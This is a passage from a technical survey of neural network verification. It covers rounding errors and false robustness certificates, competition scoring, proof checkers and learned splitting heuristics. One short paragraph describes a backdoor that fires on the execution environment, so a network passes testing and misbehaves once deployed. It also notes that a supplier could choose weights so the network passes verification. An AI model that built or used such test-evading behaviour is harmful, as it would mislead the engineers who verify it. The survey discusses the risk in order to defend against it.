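MIPVerify also rounds its own calculations, so this experiment does not fully separate the two sources of error. Murray separated them by testing a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has formally verified code. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the winning class's lead over another class by at most L·d. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L·ε at an image, moving the input by up to ε cannot change the classification. Any false certificate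 must therefore come from rounding in the network.

For three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none. Manino and colleagues also found that rounding rarely mattered for ordinary networks. When they translated competition problems into 32-bit C programs, the violation remained in 206 of the 208 problems with known counterexamples.

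Murray then added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the program loses much of the information in the original values. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false at the standard radius. For a CIFAR-10 network modified in the same way, at least 370 certificates were false, 7.9% of those issued.

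A backdoor's trigger can lie outside the input. Murray describes a backdoor from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) that responds to the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the numerical precision. A network with this backdoor could behave well on the computer where engineers test it but badly on the one where they deploy it.

For networks from a trusted source, 32-bit rounding is therefore a small risk compared with the gap between a verified property and real safety. But it is a serious risk if the supplier chooses the weights and wants the network to pass verification.

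### Margins and outward rounding

Proving slightly more than necessary, such as robustness at radius 0.1 when 0.09999 is enough, protects against numerical error only if the margin comes from a proven limit on that error, as in the calculation for y ≤ 2.5. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing, because an attacker can make the error larger. Jin and colleagues found false certificates even after subtracting 0.1 from the certified radius.

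Murray derives such a limit for Lipschitz certification. The lead of the winning class must exceed L·ε plus the largest error that rounding can cause anywhere within distance ε. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format. Measurements from one run of the network in 64-bit arithmetic can tighten the limit.

For verifiers that propagate bounds, the standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the exact value always stays between them. This makes the verifier's own calculations sound. The network also rounds when it runs, so to cover the running network the verifier must widen the bounds further to allow for that rounding. ERAN, an older verifier based on DeepPoly, does this in its GPU version, GPUPoly.

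Murray compared both methods on 32-bit networks. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies.

| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
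| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance for each product it computes, and these allowances build up through the layers. Its 32-bit figures overstate its performance because Murray used a version that leaves out part of the rounding error. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final lead and loses much less. However, the networks suit his method because they were trained for Lipschitz certification. The two methods also certify different sets of perturbations, so the losses within each method are more informative than the differences between the methods.

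Even Murray's method loses many certificates on CIFAR-10, because the inputs are large compared with the radius and rounding errors grow with input size. The network's size is not the reason, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same architecture and loses less than one point. The number format matters even more. Both methods kept all their certificates with 64-bit numbers but could not certify a single image with 16-bit numbers.

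Outward rounding can also be slow. PyRAT supports it only on CPUs, where switching between rounding directions takes a long time. As a result, PyRAT settled only one of Tsao and Talbot's nine problems within five minutes. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, a machine learning library that does not let programs choose the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot wrote their own GPU solver, JET, which rounds outward and gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two of the nine problems.

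Exact fractions avoid rounding in the verifier but require even more computation. Computing the Lipschitz constant of the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours with fractions. Murray reduced this to 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its error.

### Verifying or fixing the program

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that engineers should verify the actual program or prove that guarantees about the idealised network carry over to it. General-purpose software verifiers can already reason about floating-point code, including effects that a real-valued model leaves out. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

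Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools gave the correct answer 11% of the time on average and a wrong one 3%. Nearly all the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool classified ten faulty programs as safe. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so this approach is far from practical for the image classifiers in the table above.

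Engineers can also simplify the arithmetic by making weights and activations multiples of fixed step sizes. The exact output is then a multiple of a known step, so rounding the computed output to the nearest multiple removes any numerical error smaller than half a step. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach and point to networks whose values are only +1 or −1 as an extreme case. The traffic sign benchmark showed, however, that exact arithmetic doesn't make such networks easy to verify.

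Another option is to fix the hardware, the software library and the order of operations, and verify the network only for that environment. *TAO* notes that reproducible libraries slow programs down and take considerable engineering work. The proof also stops applying if someone moves the network to another chip or installs a faster library. Zombori and colleagues point out that if the order of additions can vary between runs, the proof has to cover every possible order.

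### How the competition treats borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to judge the verifiers. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could violate the property's constraints by a small amount and still count. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another refuted the slightly different one, and the organisers could have to accept both answers.

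In 2026, the input had to lie in X exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. If the output violated the property exactly, the tool earned full points, and any tool that had answered "holds" was penalised. If the output came within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool still earned full points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof.

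The rule can still reward a wrong answer. Suppose the property for the running example were y ≤ 2.00005, which holds because the maximum is 2. A tool that answered "violated" and submitted the input (1, 0) would earn 10 points, the same as a tool that proved the property.

The organisers call the rule a compromise because it avoids penalising tools for small numerical differences without letting the tolerance make a true property count as false. The rule can still give the wrong result in some borderline cases because the reference program also rounds. In the earlier example, where the property is y > 1, that program would output exactly 1 at x₁ = 10⁻⁸ if it used 32-bit arithmetic. The organisers would count this as a genuine violation, and a tool with a mathematically correct proof would lose 150 points.

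## Errors in verifiers and proofs that can be checked separately

Verifiers are large programs, often more than 20,000 lines long, and they contain ordinary programming mistakes that can cause wrong answers, just as rounding can. A wrong "holds" is the harder kind to notice because, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, the answer comes with no evidence, so a user can't tell from it whether the verifier mistakenly skipped half of the cases.

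Developers can look for mistakes in a verifier by testing it on questions with known answers. They can also have it output a proof that a smaller program can check.

### What the competition counts as an error

For each tool in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted the answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
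| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 errors on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Slanted digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including the AI-written vibecheck, had no errors.

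These totals combine wrong answers with right answers that lacked proper evidence. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. On safeNLP, Agate lost points on 661 properties, and other tools found that 662 of the benchmark's properties are violated. Most of Agate's answers there were probably right but came with unusable counterexamples.

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 47 violated properties, and ACT found valid counterexamples to 46 of them, so at most one of its three errors on the benchmark can be a wrong "holds". In at least two, ACT must have reported a violation of a property that holds. The published totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum on safeNLP do not show which kind of error those verifiers made.

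The count can also miss errors, because the competition accepts any "holds" answer that no tool refutes.

### Questions with known answers

Two of the competition's benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. SAT ReLU turns random logical formulas into networks, using gadgets like those in the hardness proofs described earlier. Half of its 100 formulas are satisfiable and half are not, so the designer knew every answer in advance.

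The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to include counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the benchmark's 60 properties, refuted 45 and lost points on the remaining one. SuperSimple's gradient-based attack found no counterexamples. NeuralSAT refuted 13 properties and lost points on eight. CORA proved 14 and left the other 46 undecided.

The competition still relied on the tools to find the hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using known answers for scoring in future.

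Troxell and colleagues go further with VeriStress-GT, their suite of networks built to be robust, some of which appeared in earlier sections. Five verifiers gave these answers on its 225 instances:

| Verifier | "Holds" (correct) | "Violated" (wrong) | Undecided | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
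| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances. For some networks, they computed the exact radius at which robustness ends, then asked verifiers whether the network was robust at 0.999 times that radius. A verifier that allows small violations of the constraints can then report a counterexample that does not exist.

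A test suite in which every property holds cannot reveal whether a verifier wrongly answers "holds" for a false property. In a separate test, Troxell and colleagues made the properties false by using radii larger than the exact one. They found a bug that made one popular verifier answer "holds", but withheld the verifier's name.

The bug concerned properties that can fail in several ways. For a classifier of ten digits, a counterexample is an input on which any of the nine wrong digits scores higher than the right one. The verifier must rule out all nine possibilities before it answers "holds". One of its routines, based on integer programming, checked them in turn but returned only the last result. If an attacker could make the network read a 4 as a 3 but not as a 9, and the routine checked 9 last, the verifier could wrongly answer "holds". The developers have since fixed the bug.

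Some of the suite's answers are less certain than others. For 22 instances with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched the input set for a point on the decision boundary, starting from 50 random places. They kept an instance if the search found no such point, which is strong evidence but not proof that the property holds.

### A verifier that guesses well

SobolBox's "holds" answers rest on similar evidence. It infers them from the most extreme outputs its search finds, which may fall short of the true extremes.

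SobolBox earned points for 204 "holds" answers and lost points on only two answers. It lost points for fewer errors than NeuralSAT and nnenum, which use exact methods.

SobolBox returned 204 "holds" answers, including 115 on ACAS Xu, 59 on a controller for taxiing aircraft, 20 on lattice networks and nine on image generators. These questions suited it because the networks have at most five inputs, so samples cover the input set well. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it returned no "holds" answers, although 418 of the properties hold. It was not entered in SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden violations.

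SobolBox's nine answers on image generators also show that a tool can get points for a guess. No other tool proved more than eight properties on that benchmark, so α,β-CROWN and vibecheck must each have left at least one of SobolBox's nine unproved. SobolBox still received full points because nobody submitted a counterexample.

A low error count therefore cannot show that a tool proves its answers. To show that, the tool has to supply the proof.

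### A certificate for the running example

A certificate is data that lets a separate program, the checker, confirm an answer without repeating the search. For the property y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, the certificate can list the three cases that branch and bound produced, with one line of arithmetic for each:

| Case | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2, because z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2 |
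| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2 |

The checker first confirms that the cases cover the whole square. Every input has z₁ ≤ 0 or z₁ ≥ 0, and the second case splits by the sign of z₂. The checker then verifies the three lines. Neither step depends on how the verifier chose the splits or what else it tried.

If the verifier omits a case or makes an arithmetic mistake, the checker rejects the certificate, and the user learns no more than from an "unknown" result. A checker would also have exposed the bug that Troxell and colleagues found, because a certificate for the digit classifier would need a separate argument for each of the nine wrong digits.

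### The Farkas lemma

A checker can handle all three lines of arithmetic with one rule, based on the Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about systems of linear equations and inequalities. Suppose some variables must satisfy a set of linear equations and stay within given limits. Either there are values that do so, or one can multiply the equations by suitable constants and add them up to get an equation that no values within the limits can satisfy.

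To apply the lemma, write a₁ and a₂ for the outputs of the two ReLUs. The network then satisfies

z₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0  
z₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0  
y − a₁ − a₂ = 0.

A counterexample would also have y > 2.5. In the third case, a₁ = z₁ and a₂ = z₂, so adding the three equations gives y − 2x₁ = 0. But y is more than 2.5 and x₁ is at most 1, so the left side is more than 0.5. No counterexample exists in this case, and the multipliers 1, 1, 1 are enough to show it. The other cases work the same way:

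| Case | Multipliers | Resulting equation | Left side is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 1 | y − a₂ = 0 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 1, 0, 1 | y − x₁ − x₂ = 0 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 1, 1, 1 | y − 2x₁ = 0 | 0.5 |

The first row uses the limit a₂ ≤ 2, which follows from z₂ ≤ 2.

Such multipliers prove that a case has no counterexample because every equation would hold at a counterexample, and so would any sum of their multiples. The harder half of the lemma says that suitable multipliers exist whenever the equations and limits have no solution. The checker doesn't depend on that half, because it only checks multipliers that the verifier has already found.

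### Proofs from Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs for "holds" answers. Marabou's simplex algorithm adds multiples of equations to one another, so Marabou can recover the multipliers from its calculations. The certificate is a tree with the same splits as the search and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

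Marabou also tightens the limits on its variables as it searches. Some of these steps, such as deriving a₂ ≤ 2 from z₂ ≤ 2, use the ReLU instead of a linear equation. The certificate records each of these ReLU steps as a lemma with the starting limit, the new limit, and multipliers that prove the starting limit.

On ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues obtained proofs in almost all cases, and recording them added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a proof was usually much faster than the original search.

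Proofs produced by verifiers often contain steps that don't contribute to the conclusion. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to trace which facts contributed to each contradiction and delete the others. The best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

However, Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's checker is itself a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. In the running example, each contradiction has a margin of 0.5, far larger than any rounding error. When the margin is tiny, rounding could make the checker accept an invalid proof.

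### A checker with its own proof

One remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues consider such a proof nearly infeasible for a whole verifier such as Marabou. The checker is much simpler because it contains no simplex algorithm and no rules for choosing splits. They wrote their checker in Imandra, which lets users write programs and prove theorems about them in the same language. Imandra also uses exact arithmetic, so the checker makes no rounding errors.

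The checker works through the tree from the top. At each split on a ReLU, it confirms that the ReLU belongs to the network, updates the limits for both cases and checks each one. At the end of each branch, it multiplies the equations by their coefficients, adds them up and confirms that the resulting equation cannot hold within the limits.

Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the equations, limits and ReLU constraints it was given have no common solution. At the end of each branch, this follows from the Farkas lemma. For the splits, they proved that any solution before a split also satisfies the conditions of at least one of the two resulting cases, so splitting cannot lose a counterexample. Repeating this argument from the bottom of the tree to the top proves the theorem.

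The checker was tested on two small networks, one that predicts collisions between vehicles and one that steers a robot. The times are averages per proof.

| | Vehicle collisions (137 ReLUs) | Robot navigation (32 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search | 5.40 seconds | 5.62 seconds |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 seconds | 26.72 seconds |

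Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The Imandra checker took over four times as long as the original search, although checking should be easier than searching. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing the equations in simple lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. Better data structures might speed it up considerably.

Desmartin and colleagues checked only the Marabou proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, which excluded 50 of the 506. They also switched off Marabou's ReLU-based tightening steps, because these require more than the Farkas lemma. The results show that a fully verified checker can work on real certificates, but the networks tested were far smaller than the image classifiers in the competition.

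### Certificates from other verifiers

The fastest verifiers rely mainly on bound propagation instead of simplex, so their certificates may need a different form. Duong and colleagues, who also develop NeuralSAT, have proposed their own proof format and checker.

Anyone designing such a format has to decide how much work to leave to the checker. A certificate can include the multipliers for every case, as Marabou's does, or only list the cases. Listing only the cases makes the certificate shorter, but the checker then has to compute a bound for each one. If it uses a linear programming solver for this, users have to trust that solver too.

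*TorchLean* (2026) describes a checker written in the proof language Lean. Outside solvers supply the bounds, and the checker goes through the network one operation at a time. It accepts a bound only if that bound matches what the checker computes or confirms from the previous bounds. It also checks that the operations are in the right order and that their inputs and outputs have the right shapes.

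Certificates are not yet a condition of entry to VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs for "holds" answers a longer-term goal.

### What users still have to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Without a certificate, it includes the whole verifier and any commercial optimiser or GPU library that the verifier relies on. The Imandra checker removes Marabou's search from the trusted base, but Imandra and the computer that runs it must still be correct.

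It also includes the program that turns the network into equations. The theorem by Desmartin and colleagues is about the equations and limits that the checker receives. If the translation leaves out a bias, the certificate can be valid for a different network from the one intended for use. The starting limits for the hidden units also come from a calculation outside the proof. In the running example, one of these limits could be a₂ ≤ 2. If the calculation wrongly gave a₂ ≤ 1, the checker would accept a proof of the false property y ≤ 1.5 for the first case.

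*TorchLean* reduces the risk of mistranslation by using a single definition of the network to both run and verify it. The difference between exact and rounded arithmetic, discussed in the previous section, must still be handled separately.

The property also has to be translated. The competition states properties in a language called VNN-LIB, whose first version lacked a well-defined syntax and a standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made programs for reading it. Even if the translation is correct, engineers may have chosen the wrong property.

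### Why some certificates must be long

A checker has to read the whole certificate, so a very long one is of little use. For the sum of n maxima in the section on complete verifiers, a certificate that lists every case has 2ⁿ entries.

The cutting planes from that section make the proof short. For each copy of the maximum, the certificate can include the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. This holds because x₂ ≤ 1 when the ReLU outputs 0, and because x₁ ≤ 1 when it outputs x₁ − x₂. For n = 100, the proof takes about 200 short lines, but the checker has to support a type of step that the simpler format does not allow.

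But unless NP = coNP, no format gives every true property a short certificate, as Isac and colleagues explain. If every certificate's length were bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the network and property, and the checker were efficient, then deciding whether a property holds would be in NP. Since this problem is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would then be in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

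The argument applies to every format with an efficient checker, including those based on Farkas multipliers or Lean.

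## Learned components whose proposals are checked by exact methods

A checker tests a certificate the same way whether a simplex algorithm, a person or a trained model produced it, so a learned model can help with a proof without weakening the guarantee. The model proposes a bound, a case split or a whole certificate, and exact code accepts only valid proposals. Poor proposals make the verifier run longer, compute looser bounds or return "unknown" more often. As long as the exact code is correct, the verifier never returns "holds" for a false property.

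### Proposals that cannot be wrong, and proposals that need a check

Some proposals need no individual check, because every value in the permitted range is valid. The slopes of the lower lines in bound propagation are an example, since any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a true bound. In the running example, where the minimum of y is 0, three proposals give these results:

| Proposed for both neurons | Resulting bound | Verdict |
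|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) ≥ 0 (slope 0) | y ≥ 0 | true and exact |
| ReLU(z) ≥ z (slope 1) | y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2 | true but loose |
| ReLU(z) ≥ 0.5 (slope 0, intercept 0.5) | y ≥ 1 | false, since y = 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0 |

A program can keep slopes in range by clipping them, so that a proposed slope of 1.3 becomes 1. If the model may also propose an intercept b, the program must check that the line αz + b never rises above the ReLU for z between l and u. Checking at l, 0 and u is enough, because the difference between the line and the ReLU is linear on each side of 0. The third proposal fails at z = 0, where the line equals 0.5 and the ReLU equals 0. The program can reject the line or lower it by 0.5, which gives the first proposal.

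With the clipping or the check in place, the verifier's soundness no longer depends on the model, but it still depends on the code that clips, compares and propagates bounds.

### Predictor-verifier training

In 2018, training a network to be verifiable was slow because the leading method had to find a good bound for each training image at every step. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to propose the numbers that each bound depends on.

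These numbers are Lagrange multipliers. In the running example, suppose the verifier drops the equations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and lets all four variables range freely over their intervals. To compensate, it adds the dropped equations to the quantity it wants to bound, each multiplied by a number λ:

y + λ(x₁ + x₂ − z₁) + λ(x₁ − x₂ − z₂) = 2λx₁ + (ReLU(z₁) − λz₁) + (ReLU(z₂) − λz₂).

In a real run of the network, both brackets on the left are zero and the expression equals y. For any λ, the expression's maximum over all the free variables is therefore at least the maximum of y. The expression's maximum is easy to compute because each term on the right contains only one variable.

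| λ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10 |
| 0 | 4 |
| ½ | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |

All four bounds are true, since y never exceeds 2. Setting λ = 0 gives the interval bound, and setting λ = ½ gives the bound from the triangles. In a larger network, every unit can have its own multiplier.

For a classifier, the quantity to bound is the amount by which a wrong class can outscore the correct one. Call the resulting bound ζ. If ζ is at most 0 for every wrong class, the classifier is robust at that image. The first network, the predictor P with weights w, classifies the image x. The second network, V with weights θ, receives the values inside P and the correct class c, and outputs the multipliers. Dvijotham and colleagues call V the verifier, but V only proposes multipliers, and the formula for ζ does the proving. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

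(1 − κ) · ℓ(P(x; w), c) + κ · log(1 + ζ(V(x, c; θ); x, w)),

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss and κ sets the balance between accuracy and provable robustness. Changing θ makes the bounds tighter, and changing w makes the predictor easier to verify. On two of the three data sets, the best value of κ was 1, which removes the ordinary loss altogether. The predictor still learns to classify, because the unmodified image is one of the inputs that the bound covers.

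The approach depends on a bound that is valid for any multipliers. In some other formulations, the multipliers must satisfy certain equations, or the proof works only if they are exactly optimal. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that a neural network could not supply multipliers of either kind, because its outputs are approximate.

The table shows their error rates. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

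| Data set and ε | Training method | Unmodified images | Under attack | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.77% | 52.94% | 100% |
| | On adversarial examples | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| | Kolter and Wong's earlier method | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | On adversarial examples | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| | Kolter and Wong's earlier method | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
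| | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | On adversarial examples | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

As far as Dvijotham and colleagues knew, the CIFAR-10 network was the first with a proved limit below 100%. Training on MNIST took 20 minutes. Matching the earlier method's result took 6 minutes instead of 5 hours, and they estimated that their method was about 25 times as fast after allowing for their better hardware.

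The learned multipliers account for only part of this success. Dvijotham and colleagues also trained predictors with every multiplier fixed at 0, which amounts to training with intervals. The proved limits on error were 5.00% on MNIST, 45.92% on SVHN and 72.21% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.44%, 41.52% and 70.79% for the best multiplier networks at the same κ. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a guaranteed bound of any kind, which fits the later success of interval-bound training. The CIFAR-10 limit of 73.33% corresponds to a certified accuracy of 26.67%. The best network from the 2026 competition, whose training used intervals and no multiplier network, reaches 35.49% at nearly the same radius.

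### Learning which neuron to split

A learned model can also safely choose which neuron to split in branch and bound. Whichever neuron it picks, the two resulting cases together cover every input and the search still ends, so the verifier remains sound and complete.

A bad choice can still require far more computation. Suppose the running example had 20 more inputs, each between −1 and 1 and each adding 0.01 · ReLU(xᵢ) to the output. The maximum is now 2.2, so y ≤ 2.5 still holds. If the verifier splits on z₁ and z₂, the proof again takes three cases, each with a bound of 2.2. If it splits on the 20 new neurons first, it creates about a million sign combinations, each of which needs the same three cases, for a total of more than three million.

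A method called strong branching avoids such mistakes by trying every candidate. For each neuron, the verifier computes the bounds of both halves and measures the improvement. If the original bound misses the proof by s, and the halves miss it by s₁ and s₂ (0 for a half that is proved), the improvement is

m = 1 − (s₁ + s₂)/(2s).

In the enlarged example, the first bound is 3.2, so s = 0.7. Splitting on z₁ proves one half and leaves the other unchanged, which gives m = 0.5. Splitting on one of the new neurons gives m = 0.007. But a network with thousands of unstable neurons would need thousands of bound computations before each split.

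In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching with a fraction of the computation. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and passes information along its connections. The graph is the network being verified, with its weights on the connections and the current bounds at the units. Information passes forward and backward through the layers because splitting a neuron affects the relaxations of later units as well as its own. The model then scores every unstable neuron, and the verifier splits the one with the highest score.

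Lu and Kumar also guarded against bad choices, which tend to recur because the two halves of a split closely resemble the original problem. If m falls below a threshold, their method instead uses a hand-designed rule that takes little compute. In one version, the model also learns from each of these corrections during the search.

The model was tested on robustness questions about CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table shows the average number of branches and average time. BaBSR, the best hand-designed rule at the time, estimates how much each split would tighten the bounds.

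| Questions | BaBSR | Graph network | Graph network that learns during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 579 branches, 545 s | 286 branches, 273 s | 253 branches, 209 s |
| Medium | 1,405 branches, 1,370 s | 583 branches, 592 s | 502 branches, 556 s |
| Hard | 2,494 branches, 3,128 s | 995 branches, 1,577 s | 814 branches, 1,369 s |
| Wider classifier | 843 branches, 4,137 s | 387 branches, 2,368 s | 354 branches, 2,179 s |
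| Deeper classifier | 417 branches, 4,016 s | 209 branches, 2,309 s | 199 branches, 2,220 s |

The model was trained on mostly easy questions about the smallest classifier, so the last four rows show that it also worked on harder questions and larger networks. BaBSR timed out on 41% of the hard questions, while the version that learns during the search timed out on 18%.

These experiments suited a learned rule because the verifier solved a linear program for each branch. A branch on the small classifier took about a second, and running a graph network adds little to that. Verifiers that bound many cases at once on a GPU leave less time for each choice. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), α,β-CROWN still defaults to a hand-designed rule, k-FSB, which uses BaBSR's scores to shortlist k neurons and then applies a fast approximation of strong branching to them.

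### Reinforcement learning from earlier proofs

Engineers often ask many questions about the same network, but a verifier normally starts each search from scratch. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) used reinforcement learning to apply experience from earlier questions to later ones. The model chooses which neuron to split on and which of its two cases to examine first, and it receives a penalty once the search below that split is complete. If k neurons were still undecided before the split, the penalty is the number of splits the search went on to make, divided by the maximum possible, 2ᵏ − 1.

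Training from scratch brought no gain, perhaps partly because of the penalty. With 50 open neurons, even a million splits incur only about a billionth of the maximum penalty, so the model gets almost no feedback on choices near the top of the tree. Swisa and Katz therefore first trained the model to imitate existing rules and then let it explore. They also used one of those rules for the first three splits of every search.

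The model was built into Marabou and tested on ACAS Xu, using a single processor core and a limit of one hour per question. It was trained for about two hours on roughly 5% of the questions. The table shows its results on the rest, counting each timeout as one hour.

| Splitting rule | Safety properties: timeouts out of 170 | Average time | Robustness: timeouts out of 2,970 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
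| Learned | 23 | 693 s | 122 | 328 s |
| Polarity (prefers intervals centred on zero) | 27 | 771 s | 144 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 25 | 776 s | 176 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact (tracks the effect of past splits) | 63 | 1,347 s | 563 | 750 s |

Swisa and Katz report time savings of 5.88% to 56.20%, but the largest figure comes from a comparison with the weakest rule. Against Polarity, the best of the other rules, the learned rule saved 10% on the safety properties (about 4 hours in total) and 6% on robustness (about 17 hours). These savings exceed the training time. The solver's main loop ran about 5% more often with the learned rule than with Polarity, so a shorter search does not explain the savings.

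A better splitting rule also cannot make up for a slower method of computing bounds. The three tools that settled every ACAS Xu question in the 2026 competition had under two minutes for each question, although they ran on much stronger hardware. The developers of NeuralSAT, one of the faster tools, are working on the same idea. Ladner and colleagues list *Verifying Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, among the references for NeuralSAT.

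### Certificates for systems that run in a loop

A learned model can also propose the central idea of a proof. This is common in control, where a network runs repeatedly and each output affects the next input. Following such a loop step by step is hard, and with no limit on the number of steps the general problem is undecidable. Control engineers avoid this by looking for a function of the system's state that turns a claim about all future steps into a claim about a single step.

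Let f(x) be the state one step after x, with the controller's action included. A barrier function B satisfies three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state  
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state  
B(f(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

The system starts in the set where B is at most 0, and by the third condition it can never leave that set. All unsafe states lie outside the set, so the system never reaches one.

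A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a target state, here 0. It must satisfy

V(0) = 0  
V(x) > 0 for every other state  
V(f(x)) < V(x) for every state except 0.

These conditions usually hold only in some region around the target. The proof then covers the starting points in a set V(x) ≤ c that lies inside that region.

If f and either B or V are neural networks, an ordinary verifier can check the conditions. For the third barrier condition, engineers join the networks into one that outputs both B(x) and B(f(x)). The verifier then searches for a state x where B(x) ≤ 0 and B(f(x)) > 0.

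### Guessing and correcting a certificate

Nobody has a general recipe for finding such functions, so engineers train a network to guess one and correct it with counterexamples. A small system shows how this works. At each step, x₁ becomes ½x₁ + x₂ and x₂ becomes ½x₂. A natural first guess for a Lyapunov function is

V(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|,

which is a ReLU network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The verifier finds the counterexample (0, 1). The next state is (1, ½), so V rises from 1 to 1.5. The system itself is fine, and from this state it goes on to (1, ¼) and (¾, ⅛) and approaches 0. Only the guess was wrong. The counterexample indicates that x₂ needs a larger weight, and a second guess works:

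V(x) = |x₁| + 4|x₂|  
V(f(x)) = |½x₁ + x₂| + 2|x₂| ≤ ½|x₁| + 3|x₂| ≤ ¾V(x).

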